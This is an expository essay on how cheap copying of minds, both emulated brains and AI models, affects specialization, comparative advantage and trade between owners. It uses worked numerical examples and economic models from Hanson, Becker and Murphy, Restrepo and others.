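# Cheap copying of minds and the gains from specialization and trade among distinct agents

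## Copying a mind, and why separate agents trade

If a mind is software, whoever holds it can copy it. Economists and writers on AI have argued since the 1990s about how this would affect specialization and trade. Human workers cannot copy their skills to someone else. A surgeon who needs bookkeeping done has to hire a bookkeeper or spend years becoming one, so people stick to one line of work and buy the rest from others. A copied mind has all the skills of the original from the start. An economy of such minds might still have many kinds of workers who trade with each other, or copies of one well-trained mind might fill every job and have no reason to trade with anyone.

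The software minds in this debate are either emulated human brains, which nobody has built, or AI models, which thousands of firms already rent.

### Copying, forking, retraining and merging

An em, short for whole brain emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as that person would. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), uses the older word "upload" and describes how one might be made. Engineers would learn to model small units of the brain, such as single cells, then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works. To copy the em, they would read out its state and write it to new hardware. The two minds would be identical for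 an instant, then diverge as different things happened to them.

Forking a mind means copying it and letting the copies have different experience or training. Suppose a lawyer em forks on Monday, and one copy goes to work at a shipping firm and the other at a hospital. By Friday they are still much the same person, but each knows things the other doesn't, such as which clerk answers the phone and which clause everyone ignores. Economists call this local knowledge, which is knowledge of particular circumstances that those on the spot have and can't easily pass on.

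Retraining fits an existing mind to a new task. An em would retrain as people do, by study and practice. Faster hardware would let it finish studying sooner by the outside clock, but Hanson pointed out that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, and early on those colleagues would run at human speed. Merging puts what several forks have learned back into one mind, and it is hard to see how anyone would do this with ems. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book-length forecast of an em economy, assumes that people still understand brains too poorly to reorganize an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Splicing a year of one copy's memories into another seems to be the sort of reorganization this assumption excludes.

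An AI model is easier to copy. It is a file of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of a large network of simple calculations affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs. The model's lasting skill is stored in that file, so copying the file copies the model.

Forks of an AI model can be shallow or deep. A running copy's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it differs from other copies only in its context, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation it is working from. Clearing the context removes the difference. Retraining, also called fine-tuning, creates a deeper fork, because a developer adjusts the weights further on new material, such as tax cases, and produces a second set of weights. Developers can try to merge forks by averaging their weights, by training one copy on the material that both forks collected,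 or by distillation, which is training one model to reproduce the outputs of one or more others. Distillation does not require access to the original weights. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign.

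### What a copy costs

"Copying is cheap" runs together three costs that behave quite differently: training a mind once, storing a copy of it, and running a copy.

Training is expensive, and how expensive depends on what one counts. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. (Compute is the hardware and energy needed to train or run a mind.) About $500 million of that went to the final training runs that produced released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs were also a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, at roughly 23 and 12 percent. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run to date as rising from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions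 now.

Storing a copy costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive. Hanson estimates that archive copies of ems would be cheap enough to save one at least every five minutes of the em's own time.

Running a copy costs money for every hour it works. In Hanson's account, an em's hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so an em that thinks a thousand times faster than a human costs about a thousand times as much per hour. AI developers also rent much of their hardware by the hour, and Denain and Wu assume that one AI chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

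The price of running a model of fixed ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of ability, according to Epoch AI. Copying a model's file is free, but running the copies takes hardware, which still limits how many can work at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at the same time if they use the strongest models, or billions if they use efficient open ones. The world has more than three billion human workers, though the comparison is loose because an AI agent does not sleep and may work much faster than a person.

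A small formula puts the three together. Call the training cost *T*, the total hours that all copies work *H*, and the running cost per hour *r*. Leaving out storage, an hour of work costs

*T*/*H* + *r*.

If *T* is $500 million and *r* is, for illustration, $2, each hour of work costs $502 when the copies work a million hours in total, and $2.50 when they work a billion. Replacing *T* with the whole $5 billion of research raises the cost over a billion hours to $7 an hour. A human profession can't spread one training cost over all its workers in this way, because each new worker has to be trained.

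### Lineages and owners

A lineage is all the copies and retrained descendants of one trained mind. Hanson calls all the em copies of one original human a clan. An owner is the party that directs a mind's work and keeps the proceeds. Lineage and ownership are different things, as today's AI industry shows.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers each paying more than $100,000 a year. Anthropic offers only a handful of models at a time, so thousands of these firms must be directing copies of the same weights. Anthropic keeps the weights and charges for their use. Each customer decides what its copies do and keeps what they produce, so the customer is their owner in the sense relevant here. A single lineage can therefore have thousands of owners, some of which compete directly with each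 other.

MiniMax shows the reverse. It runs Hailuo, a family of models that generate video, and also a language model called M2. Denain and Wu report that Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's 2025 revenue. This is one owner with at least two lineages. (Distillation does not turn M2 into a Claude, by the way. A distilled model has weights of its own, so it belongs to a separate lineage that has learned from another.)

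### Why two workers trade

Two hypothetical workers, A and B, can both make designs and write code. In an hour, A can make 10 designs or write 10 units of code, while B can make 4 designs or write 8 units of code. Each has two hours.

A is better at both jobs but can still gain from trading with B, because they give up different amounts of one job to do the other. In the time each needs for one design, A could write one unit of code and B could write two. A therefore gives up less code per design, while B gives up only half a design per unit of code, compared with A's whole one. An agent has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less other work to do that task than another agent would. A has the comparative advantage in design and B has it in code, even though A writes code faster.

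If A and B each work alone and split their time evenly between design and code, they make a total of 14 designs and 18 units of code. If B only codes, B produces 16 units. A makes all 14 designs in 1.4 hours and spends the remaining 0.6 hours producing 6 units of code. The total is then 14 designs and 22 units of code.

| | A has | B has | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 10 designs, 10 code | 4 designs, 8 code | 14 designs, 18 code |
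| B only codes, A covers the rest | 14 designs, 6 code | 0 designs, 16 code | 14 designs, 22 code |
| A then swaps 4 designs for 6 code | 10 designs, 12 code | 4 designs, 10 code | 14 designs, 22 code |

The last row depends on the rate at which A and B exchange code for designs. B will give anything under two units of code for a design, because B would have to forgo two units to make one itself. A will accept anything over one. At a rate of one and a half, each ends up two units of code better off than when working alone.

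Suppose instead that A and B have the same owner, who sets B to code, lets A cover the rest, and collects the same 22 units. Nobody has traded anything, so the four extra units are gains from specialization but not gains from trade. Gains from specialization are the extra output when minds concentrate on different tasks, whoever owns them. Gains from trade are the extra value when separate owners exchange goods or services instead of each providing for itself. With two owners, the four units are both, which is probably why people so often use the terms interchangeably.

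Trade can also benefit agents with identical minds. If two firms rent the same model, but one has a copper mine and the other a wheat farm, they will still want to swap copper for wheat. So a proof that copies of one mind have no need to specialize would not show that trade stops. Copies might also specialize without trading, if one owner holds them all.

The example leaves out coordination cost, which is what minds working together lose to communicating, monitoring, bargaining and preventing cheating. If this exceeds four units of code, A and B are better off working separately. A single owner avoids haggling over price but still has to explain the work and check it. The example also limits A to two hours, and copying A removes that limit.

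### From uploads to AI models

Hanson's 1994 essay raised this worry with the example of an upload who is a contract lawyer and is offered money for a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy's wages would support a life worth living. If she keeps agreeing on those terms, wages for contract lawyers fall to about the lowest that any such upload will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of her. In trades where no upload has experience, a copy could borrow the money to learn. Hanson compared the economics to software, which sells for more than the cost of making another copy because the price has to recover a large initial outlay. He also raised a doubt about the whole scenario, that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades.

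Hanson's lawyers stay separate people, though. The copy starts with no money, earns her own wages and repays her own loan. The lineage therefore has many owners, who have as much reason to trade as anyone else.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, questioned whether copies would act as separate agents. He began with a way to get more work out of the same hardware, which was to save an em at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour or so. Most people would refuse to work on such terms, but the members of what Shulman called a superorganism would accept them. A superorganism is a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and such a group behaves much more like a single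 owner. Hanson's 2016 book also describes many short-lived copies, but its economy still has firms, wages and markets.

Interest then shifted to AI models. Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people do. Ngo argued that even developers who train only one AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times, and that the copies would start out alike, each able to take several roles. In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *What fully automated firms will look like*, about companies staffed and managed entirely by AIs. Patel explicitly set emulations aside and emphasized what digital workers can do that people cannot, including merging.

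*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay aimed at economists who expect AIs to form markets, argues that markets exist because people cannot share what is in their heads, whereas an AI that masters contract law could pass on the relevant weights "like copying a file". It questions why such minds would "remain separate enough to need trade". In the comments, one reader suggested that copies that keep learning on the job might diverge until their weights can no longer be merged. Another objected that a copy working elsewhere would lack internal documents and private information. Neither the essay nor the commenters offer experimental evidence on whether AIs could share skills instantly.

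*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that economists have largely studied AI as a tool that firms use in production, and sets out questions about AI agents as economic actors. A more speculative essay, *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), borrows from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of buying something in the market with the cost of organizing it in-house. Fast communication between minds lowers both costs. Minds should split into ever narrower specialists that depend on one another if the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster, and merge into a few very large minds if the cost of internal coordination does. The essay predicts some of each, with narrow specialists at the bottom and larger unified minds forming above them.

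## The argument that one lineage could fill every role

The case for one large lineage doing all the work comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents trade because they differ in skill and cannot hand their skills over.
2. Copying and retraining hand skills over cheaply.
3. Work within a lineage costs no more to coordinate than work between lineages.
4. So a lineage has nothing to buy from another lineage.

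Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel reached this conclusion by comparing three kinds of society. In a forum post aimed at economists who expect people and AIs to prosper by trading with each other, Gietelink Oldenziel proposed that trade and specialization matter mainly among many individuals who differ in skills and resources and can transfer skills only to a limited extent.

| | Biology | Human economy | AI society |
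|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | genes, but not brains | none | minds and machines |
| Communication | very little or none | medium | very high |
| Relations | highly adversarial | mostly cooperative | minimally adversarial? |
| Planning | none | medium | on a cosmic scale? |
| Specialization | much | much | little? |
| Sovereign individuals | vastly many | many, somewhat sovereign | perhaps one? |

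The AI column is a forecast, as its question marks indicate, and the row on specialization is its weakest part. Biology and the human economy differ in nearly every other row, yet both have a great deal of specialization, so the comparison gives no sign that specialization declines as copying gets easier. The human body also fits a forecast of little trade much better than a forecast of little specialization. *What fully automated firms will look like* points out that every cell carries the whole genome, though only 10 to 20 percent of the protein-coding regions are active in any one cell. Liver cells and nerve cells descend from one original and do very different work under what amounts to a single owner.

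Gietelink Oldenziel had listed Matthew Barnett among the economists in question, and Barnett replied that the description didn't fit him well. Barnett expects people to become economically obsolete, though peacefully, and to keep trading as retired people do, by exchanging property and government benefits for what they need. When Gietelink Oldenziel asked how many different AI individuals there would be, Barnett answered that it depends on how one counts them. Most AIs will lack bodies and will share information more easily than people can, so counting them is a bit like counting ants, where one could count either ants or colonies. For questions about trade, the relevant count is the number of owners, however similar the minds they direct.

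Dwarkesh Patel's version of the argument starts with a firm that once had to search for rare talent. It could instead buy compute and run more copies of its best engineer, or of a whole team that has worked well together, and the cost of filling a role would fall to the cost of the compute. Patel also imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, which would want what the chief executive wants and might pool what they learn. This is premise 3, which Patel assumes rather than shows. He then asks why a firm that can make any worker it needs would "ever pay some markup for another firm".

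Patel doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable, although Ronald Coase's reasoning implies that firms should grow much larger when their internal communication gets easier. Communication between exact copies is about as easy as it can be. Patel gives only 25 percent odds that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Patel's question is about owners, whereas Gietelink Oldenziel's comparison is about minds, so an answer to one does not settle the other.

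### Running A on B's machine

In the earlier example, A makes 10 designs or 10 units of code an hour, and B makes 4 designs or 8 units of code. With two hours each, they make 14 designs and 22 units of code when B makes only code. Now suppose that both are software and that A runs as well on B's machine as on its own. Running A on both machines gives four hours of A's work. The 14 designs take 1.4 hours, and the other 2.6 hours produce 26 units of code, four more than A and B made by trading.

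B still has a comparative advantage in code, but this no longer helps B, because each machine-hour used to run B could be used to run A instead.

Suppose machine time rents for $2 an hour and anyone may run A without paying a fee. An hour of A's work makes 10 units of code, so competition pushes the price down to 20 cents a unit. An hour of B's work makes 8 units, which sell for $1.60, so running B loses 40 cents an hour and nobody will keep doing it.

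So a copyable mind stays in use only if it does some task better than its rivals per unit of compute. A weaker mind can do this if it needs less compute to run. If B needed only half a machine, two copies of B could write 16 units an hour on the same machine where A writes 10, and B would take over the coding.

### Comparative advantage when labor is copyable

The outcome is different if B is a person, because nobody can run A on B's brain. In an hour, B can write 8 units of code, sell them for $1.60 and keep the money. B will choose code because an hour of design work would bring in only 80 cents.

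Noah Smith built the best-known optimistic argument about AI and jobs on this difference. Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024 and reposted with clarifications two years later, holds that comparative advantage protects a worker where there are "producer-specific constraints", meaning limits that apply to one producer and not to the other. Compute is such a constraint because it limits how much AI there can be, while people don't run on it. In Smith's example, some quantity of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The human should still see the patient, because using the AI there would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

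Smith concedes that people and AI both need energy. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people could end up like horses after cars arrived. Horses were still good at pulling things, but the land and human labor used to keep them had become worth more elsewhere.

Smith's condition fails when both workers are software. Compute is the limit on both A and B, and any machine that can run one can run the other. So even if Smith is right about people, the argument doesn't show that a second lineage would still have a role.

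Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out the human case as a formal model. It assumes that AI can eventually reproduce every kind of human work at some finite cost in compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For each type of work,

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *X* is the amount done, *L* is the human labor put into it, *Q* is the compute put into it, and *α* is the compute needed to reproduce one unit of human work. Once compute contributes to all the work that growth depends on, an hour of human labor in that work is worth the compute it saves. People do best in the task where *α* is largest. In the example, an hour of B's time replaces 0.8 hours of A's in coding and 0.4 hours in design, so B codes and earns 0.8 times the price of a machine-hour, the same $1.60.

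In Restrepo's model, AI does at least part of every essential task, although comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, might seem to imply that AI should leave some of those tasks to people. If AI did only half of the essential tasks, that half would expand as compute grew, but the human half would stay the same size and limit growth. Ricardo's two-country example requires only one country to specialize. The other, if it is large enough, makes both goods and sets their relative price, much as A makes all the designs and some of the code. People may keep some kinds of work to themselves in Restrepo's model, but only work that the economy can grow without, perhaps crafts or hospitality, and the cost of automating that work still caps their pay.

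What people would earn is a separate question from whether they would work. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a reply to a teaching tool by Seb Krier of DeepMind, argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. According to the essay, the price of human labor would approach zero if AI workers were cheap and easy enough to create. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI, although labor's share of total income goes to zero.

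The two claims can be reconciled. Suppose machine time drops from $2 an hour to 2 cents, and the price of code falls with it to a fifth of a cent. B, the person, now earns 1.6 cents an hour. That still buys 8 units of code, but it buys hardly any land, and hardly any food if the land and energy needed to grow it stay scarce. Restrepo's wages are measured in what the economy as a whole produces, whereas the essay is about whether people can afford food.

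David Deming, a Harvard economist who argued in 2026 that even superintelligence won't end human work, names Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluator METR as a friendly adversary on whether comparative advantage survives "free, infinitely replicable AI". But AI can be replicable without being free. Replicability alone puts B out of work if B is a program, but if B is a person, B is in trouble only if compute also becomes very cheap or if those running it outbid people for things they need.

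Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) expects compute to stay scarce, partly because chips are approaching the size of atoms. It estimates that transistor density can improve about 140-fold more, less than the 280-fold fall from 2022 to 2024 in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The comparison is weak because part of that fall came from smaller and better-trained models, and a limit on transistor density wouldn't stop such improvements. The article's other reason, that people find new uses for compute as it gets cheaper, seems stronger.

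Steven Byrnes's *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) disputes that the price of AI labor would settle. Byrnes counts the chips, electricity and perhaps robots as part of AGI, which brings two well-supported economic principles into conflict, a problem he had already raised in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. One is that when the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labor keeps its value. The other is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, producers get better at making it and its cost falls. AGI would be labor that factories can make, so its high value would lead to more production, which would lower its cost and lead to more production again.

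One commenter replied that supply and demand can balance at every moment while the price keeps changing, and that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the loop. Byrnes thought engineers would find ways around most shortages. Program B gains nothing either way, because however fast the supply of machines grows, the owner of each new machine still chooses between 10 units of code an hour and B's 8.

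### When B is better at something

Now let B write 12 units of code an hour while everything else stays the same. If each mind keeps to its own machine, B codes for two hours and makes 24 units. A makes the 14 designs in 1.4 hours and writes 6 units of code in the remaining 0.6, for a total of 30 units of code. Running a copy of B on A's machine for those 0.6 hours would yield 7.2 units instead and bring the total to 31.2.

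A's owner could also retrain A until it codes as well as B. A then does everything, and its 2.6 hours of coding at 12 units an hour again produce 31.2 units.

| Arrangement | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A does everything, without retraining | 14 | 26 |
| A and B each work on their own machine | 14 | 30 |
| B's copies also use A's spare time | 14 | 31.2 |
| A, retrained to match B, does everything | 14 | 31.2 |

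Retraining A therefore changes who collects the money for coding skill and leaves output where it was. If anything the economy is slightly worse off, because somebody has spent resources teaching A a skill that B already had. (The exception is when B's owner charges so much that some buyers go without, in which case a second supplier can raise output.)

A's owner will still do it if it saves money. Let *F* be the one-time cost of retraining, *H* the hours of work needed, *r* the cost of running either mind for an hour, and *m* the markup that the supplier charges on top of *r*. Hiring the supplier costs (*r* + *m*)*H*. Retraining and then doing the work in-house costs *F* + *rH*. The running cost cancels, so retraining is cheaper when

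*F* < *mH*,

that is, when its fixed cost is below the supplier's markup times the hours needed. This assumes that the retrained mind is as good as the specialist and no more expensive to run. If it costs an extra *c* an hour, the right-hand side shrinks to (*m* − *c*)*H*.

Suppose retraining costs $3 million and the specialist charges a markup of $2 an hour. A firm that needs a million hours would pay $2 million in markup and should hire the specialist, but one that needs five million hours would pay $10 million and should retrain. The specialist can respond by offering the larger firm a markup just under 60 cents, so the option to retrain holds the price down even if no firm uses it. The markup also can't exceed the value of two units of code an hour, because in the example B produces 12 units an hour and an untrained A produces 10.

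Under this rule, the answer to Patel's question is that a firm should pay the markup whenever learning the skill would cost more. The rule also implies that copying helps sellers as well as buyers. If a hundred firms each need a million hours, a specialist who spent $3 million on training can recover it with a markup of 3 cents an hour. Any one of those firms would have to save $3 an hour to justify retraining A for its own use. But the developer of A could retrain it once and offer the result to all hundred firms, matching the specialist's scale. Because the developer can spread the training cost over all the hours a lineage works, retraining a very widely used lineage can be justified for almost any skill that carries a noticeable markup.

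*How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade, morals, jobs with AI*, a reply to Byrnes by an economics teacher, adds a reason to expect concentration. Introductory textbooks explain why most markets have many firms by assuming that each firm's cost per extra unit rises as it produces more. The teacher thinks that cost often falls in the long run, so a few dominant firms might be the normal outcome. A copied mind fits this pattern well, because its training cost per hour of work falls as its copies work more hours. This is a reason to have one supplier of each skill, but showing that the same lineage should supply every skill would take a further argument.

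### What owners still trade

When A replaces B on B's machine in the original example, B's owner gets rent from A's owner instead of B's work. Under the earlier trade, B's owner ended up with 4 designs and 10 units of code, and A's owner with 10 designs and 12 units. Running A on both machines produces four more units of code. If A's owner pays 4 designs and 12 units of code in rent, A's owner keeps 10 designs and 14 units, and each owner has two more units of code than under the earlier trade.

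An em who owns the machine it runs on would find this less comfortable, because it stops running if it rents out its only machine. It could save the rent and later buy time on cheaper, slower hardware, or own enough machines to rent some out and run on one, but it could not support itself by coding. Like Barnett's retired humans, it would have property to exchange but no labor that anyone wants.

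Owners could rent or sell energy, land and raw materials in the same way. They could also license minds. If B writes 12 units of code an hour, B's owner can let other people run B on their own machines and collect the markup without supplying hardware. Patel expects intellectual property to gain value because a company whose rivals can copy its kind of worker has little else to protect it.

All of this assumes that owners can keep what they own. Byrnes complains that economics courses teach students to compare trade with isolation, when a strong party may also have the option of taking what it wants by force. In the example, A's owner could seize B's machine, pay no rent and keep all 14 designs and 26 units of code. The gains from trade give A's owner no reason to refrain, so the reason has to come from law, from B's ability to fight back, or from A's owner not wanting to steal.

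### Which premise each objection attacks

Premise 1 describes only trade in skilled work. The copper mine and the wheat farm are counterexamples to it, and Gietelink Oldenziel's own conditions for trade include different resources as well as different skills. Even if the rest of the argument holds, it shows only that a lineage would not need to buy labor.

The word "cheaply" in premise 2 can be disputed. A specialist with many customers may charge less than the cost of retraining, as the make-or-buy rule allows. The copy may also lack some of what makes a worker useful. In Patel's example, General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its self-driving software.

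The commenter who defended market equilibrium against Byrnes also argued that as an organization grows, it needs more management and more meetings, and at some point each extra unit of output costs more. Byrnes replied that this limits the size of a firm, not the size of an industry, because once one firm gets bloated, others can enter and undercut it. Those other firms could all rent the same lineage, so the objection as it stands doesn't challenge premise 3. Evidence that copies of one mind are hard to coordinate because they are copies would challenge it. Byrnes expects AGI to make coordination much easier, as Wei Dai had argued earlier.

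Coordination costs can also support the argument. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, which Seyed M. Hosseini co-wrote, points out that people don't employ chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees must have a comparative advantage in something. Training and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. A lineage that found outsiders this hard to work with would have a reason to do the work itself, even where outsiders were better at it.

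Comparative advantage challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion because it gives a reason to buy from someone who is worse at everything. That reason applies to people, since nobody can convert their time into compute, but not to programs that compete for the same machines. A program like the improved B, which does one thing better per unit of compute, is a stronger counterexample, at least until somebody finds it worthwhile to retrain A.

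Barnett's reply bears on the words "another lineage" in the conclusion. Two forks of one lawyer, one at a hospital and one at a shipping firm, belong to the same lineage by the definition used here. The hospital pays for shipping advice however the forks are counted, but someone who counted them as two individuals would describe the purchase as trade between minds.

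## What copying does to the gains from specialization

In the earlier example, A and B simply have different skills. Among people, most such differences come from training. A surgeon and a bookkeeper could probably have swapped careers at eighteen, and each is now better at their own job because they spent years learning it. People may differ mainly because they benefit from specializing, so it matters whether copying offers another way to get the same benefit.

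Economists have disagreed about whether identical workers would gain by dividing their work. Murray Rothbard's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* quotes Ludwig von Mises, who thought that division of labor would have no advantages if land were the same everywhere and all people were equal. That would support the argument for a single lineage, since copies are as equal as workers can be. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2007) retells James Buchanan's counterexample of a hundred identical hunters. In a group that large, one can profit by giving up hunting to sell take-out meals to the rest. The blog traces this idea to Adam Smith, who thought that larger markets lead to specialization, whereas Ricardo's account starts with differences between traders.

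### Why identical workers divide their labor

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) modeled Smith's case, in which workers are identical at birth and specialization creates the differences between them. Making the economy's one product requires a very large number of tasks, which the model represents as the points on a line from 0 to 1. A worker who does a hundredth of the tasks covers a stretch 0.01 long. Total output equals the output of the task furthest behind, just as a factory with ten car bodies and six engines can finish only six cars.

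Each worker has one unit of time, say a forty-year career, and divides it between training and work. Output on a task is working time multiplied by productivity, and productivity is proportional to

*H*^*γ* · *t*^*θ*,

where *t* is the time spent training for that task, *H* is general knowledge, and *γ* and *θ* set how strongly each of them raises productivity. If *θ* is 0.5, a worker has to train four times as long to become twice as productive.

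Specializing pays in spite of these diminishing returns. A worker who drops half the tasks can give each remaining task twice the training and twice the working time, so output on it rises by a factor of 2^0.5 × 2, or about 2.83. Two workers who split the tasks between them therefore make 2.83 times as much as one worker alone, while two workers who each do everything make only twice as much. In general, a team of *n* specialists makes

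*A* · *H*^*γ* · *n*^(1+*θ*),

which is *A* · *H*^*γ* · *n*^*θ* per member. The constant *A* depends on how effective training is, and it assumes that workers divide their time in the best way. The best division puts *θ*/(1+*θ*) of their time into training, which is a third when *θ* is 0.5.

*Earning More by Doing Less* (Alon 2018) applies a similar idea to American education. In Alon's model, students learn more efficiently when they concentrate on fewer skills, and school and college curricula did become more specialized from 1870 to 2000. Alon calculates that specialization can account for roughly 29 percent of the rise in the extra pay that skilled workers earn. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how people learn, because the curricula are evidence only that students narrowed their studies.

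### What limits the size of a team

Under this formula, output per member keeps rising with *n*, so everyone in the market should join one team. Becker and Murphy think coordination costs usually limit a team's size long before it includes everyone in the market. Members of a larger team have more reason to shirk because each gets a smaller share of its output. Any specialist the others can't do without may hold out for more money, and adding specialists makes it more likely that a misunderstanding between two of them will stop production.

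If *C*(*n*) is the coordination cost per member, each member's net output is

*A* · *H*^*γ* · *n*^*θ* − *C*(*n*).

A team is at its best size when adding one more specialist would raise output and coordination cost per member by the same amount. Suppose that *A* · *H*^*γ* is 1, *θ* is 0.5 and the cost per member is *cn*, which is proportional to team size. The best size is then 1/(4*c*²). With *c* at 0.05, the best team has 100 members, and each produces 10 and loses 5 to coordination. Halving *c* to 0.025 raises the best size to 400 and each member's net output from 5 to 10.

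More knowledge also makes the best team larger. Doubling *A* · *H*^*γ* while *c* stays at 0.05 raises the best team size from 100 to 400. Becker and Murphy use this effect to explain why probably no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, while over 75 percent of American physicians were by the time they wrote.

Becker and Murphy's evidence that coordination is the usual limit on specialization consists mostly of everyday cases. Most pediatricians in a city don't specialize in one childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several narrow specialists to find out. A large city also has many pediatricians with much the same skills, which would be odd if a shortage of patients were all that kept them from specializing further. Becker and Murphy admit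 that such cases could have other explanations, such as doctors serving separate neighborhoods.

*The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same trade-off to study how firms rearrange jobs when AI automates part of the work. In the paper's model, a firm that gives each worker a narrower set of tasks pays less in wages but has more workers to coordinate.

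### A generalist who can be copied

Becker and Murphy wrote about people and did not consider copying. The argument below extends their model to minds that can be copied, and no data support this extension.

Suppose one generalist trains for a time *t*, spread evenly over all the tasks. Its owner then makes copies until the lineage has used *k* units of time, counting both the training and the copies' work. Productivity at every task is proportional to *t*^*θ*, and *k* − *t* units are left for working, so output is proportional to

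*t*^*θ* · (*k* − *t*).

Longer training makes every copy better but leaves less time for work. Output is greatest when *t* = *θk*/(1+*θ*), the same share of total time that the specialists spend on training. At that point the lineage makes *A* · *H*^*γ* · *k*^(1+*θ*), the same amount that *k* specialists make before coordination costs.

The table compares three ways of using 100 units of time when *θ* is 0.5. *H*^*γ* and the constant for the effectiveness of training are both set to 1, so *A* · *H*^*γ* is about 0.385. The second column gives the depth of training, measured as the time one mind would need to learn every task that well.

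| Arrangement | Depth of training | Total training time | Total working time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generalists, trained separately | 0.33 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 38.5 |
| 100 specialists | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 385 |
| One generalist, copied | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 385 |

All three arrangements spend the same amount of time on training. The separately trained generalists waste most of theirs because all hundred learn the same things. Specialists avoid this duplication by each learning something different, and a copied generalist avoids it by learning everything once. In this model, people gain from specialization only because it reduces duplicated training, and copying reduces it just as much.

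Coordination costs break the tie in the generalist's favor. Each copy can make the whole product alone, so it bears only the coordination cost of a one-member team. In the example with *c* at 0.05, specialists in their best team of 100 net 5 each. A generalist copied over 100 units of time makes 10 per unit and loses only 0.05 to coordination, which leaves 9.95. Its output per unit keeps rising beyond 100 units, as long as there is compute to run more copies and demand for what they make. Smith's view that the size of the market sets the limit therefore fits copied generalists better than it fits Becker and Murphy's human teams.

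If the pediatricians were software, somebody could train one of them in every childhood disease and copy the result, and parents would need only one appointment. Becker and Murphy also observe that joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in health economics, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment than a law degree. If one em became both a doctor and an economist, every hospital that wanted such a person could have a copy.

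Copies might still divide up the work on a given morning, because sharing equipment can save effort even when everyone has the same skills. Buchanan's hunters may gain from having a cook partly because one fire can cook breakfast for everybody. That would be just as true if they were all copies who cooked equally well, though they could take turns cooking.

The formula for AI models is almost the same. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, start from two assumptions. Doubling the compute used to run a model doubles its output, because twice as many copies can work. Developers can also get the same output with more training compute and less running compute, so that multiplying the first by *x* lets them divide the second by *x*^*c*. (This *c* has nothing to do with coordination cost.) Output must then be proportional to

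*I* · *T*^*c*,

where *I* is the compute for running the model and *T* is the compute for training it. *I* corresponds to *k* − *t* in the extended model, *T* to *t*, and *c* to *θ*.

Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A developer would then do best to spend half its compute on training, and doubling the total would quadruple output. If *θ* were also 1 in the extended model, copying one generalist over 100 units of time would yield a hundred times as much as training a hundred generalists separately, instead of ten times as much. But developers can usually trade training compute for running compute only over a few orders of magnitude, and more training probably stops helping any one product at some point. The formula also doesn't account for breadth, since *T* covers all the compute spent on a model however many tasks it learns, so it can't show whether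 one broad model would do better than ten narrow ones trained with the same total compute.

### What still favors specialists

Specialists can still do better than a generalist if a mind has limited capacity, if skills interfere with each other, if a broad mind costs more to run, or if one mind would need too long to learn everything in sequence. The generalist's handicap must outweigh what the specialists lose to coordination. With *c* at 0.05, it would have to cut the generalist's output roughly in half before the best team of specialists did better.

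The generalist in the table trains for 33.3 units, where one unit is a worker's whole time. If that unit is a forty-year career, the generalist studies for about 1,333 years, compared with a little over 13 for each specialist. The specialists can also study at the same time, while the generalist has to take one subject after another.

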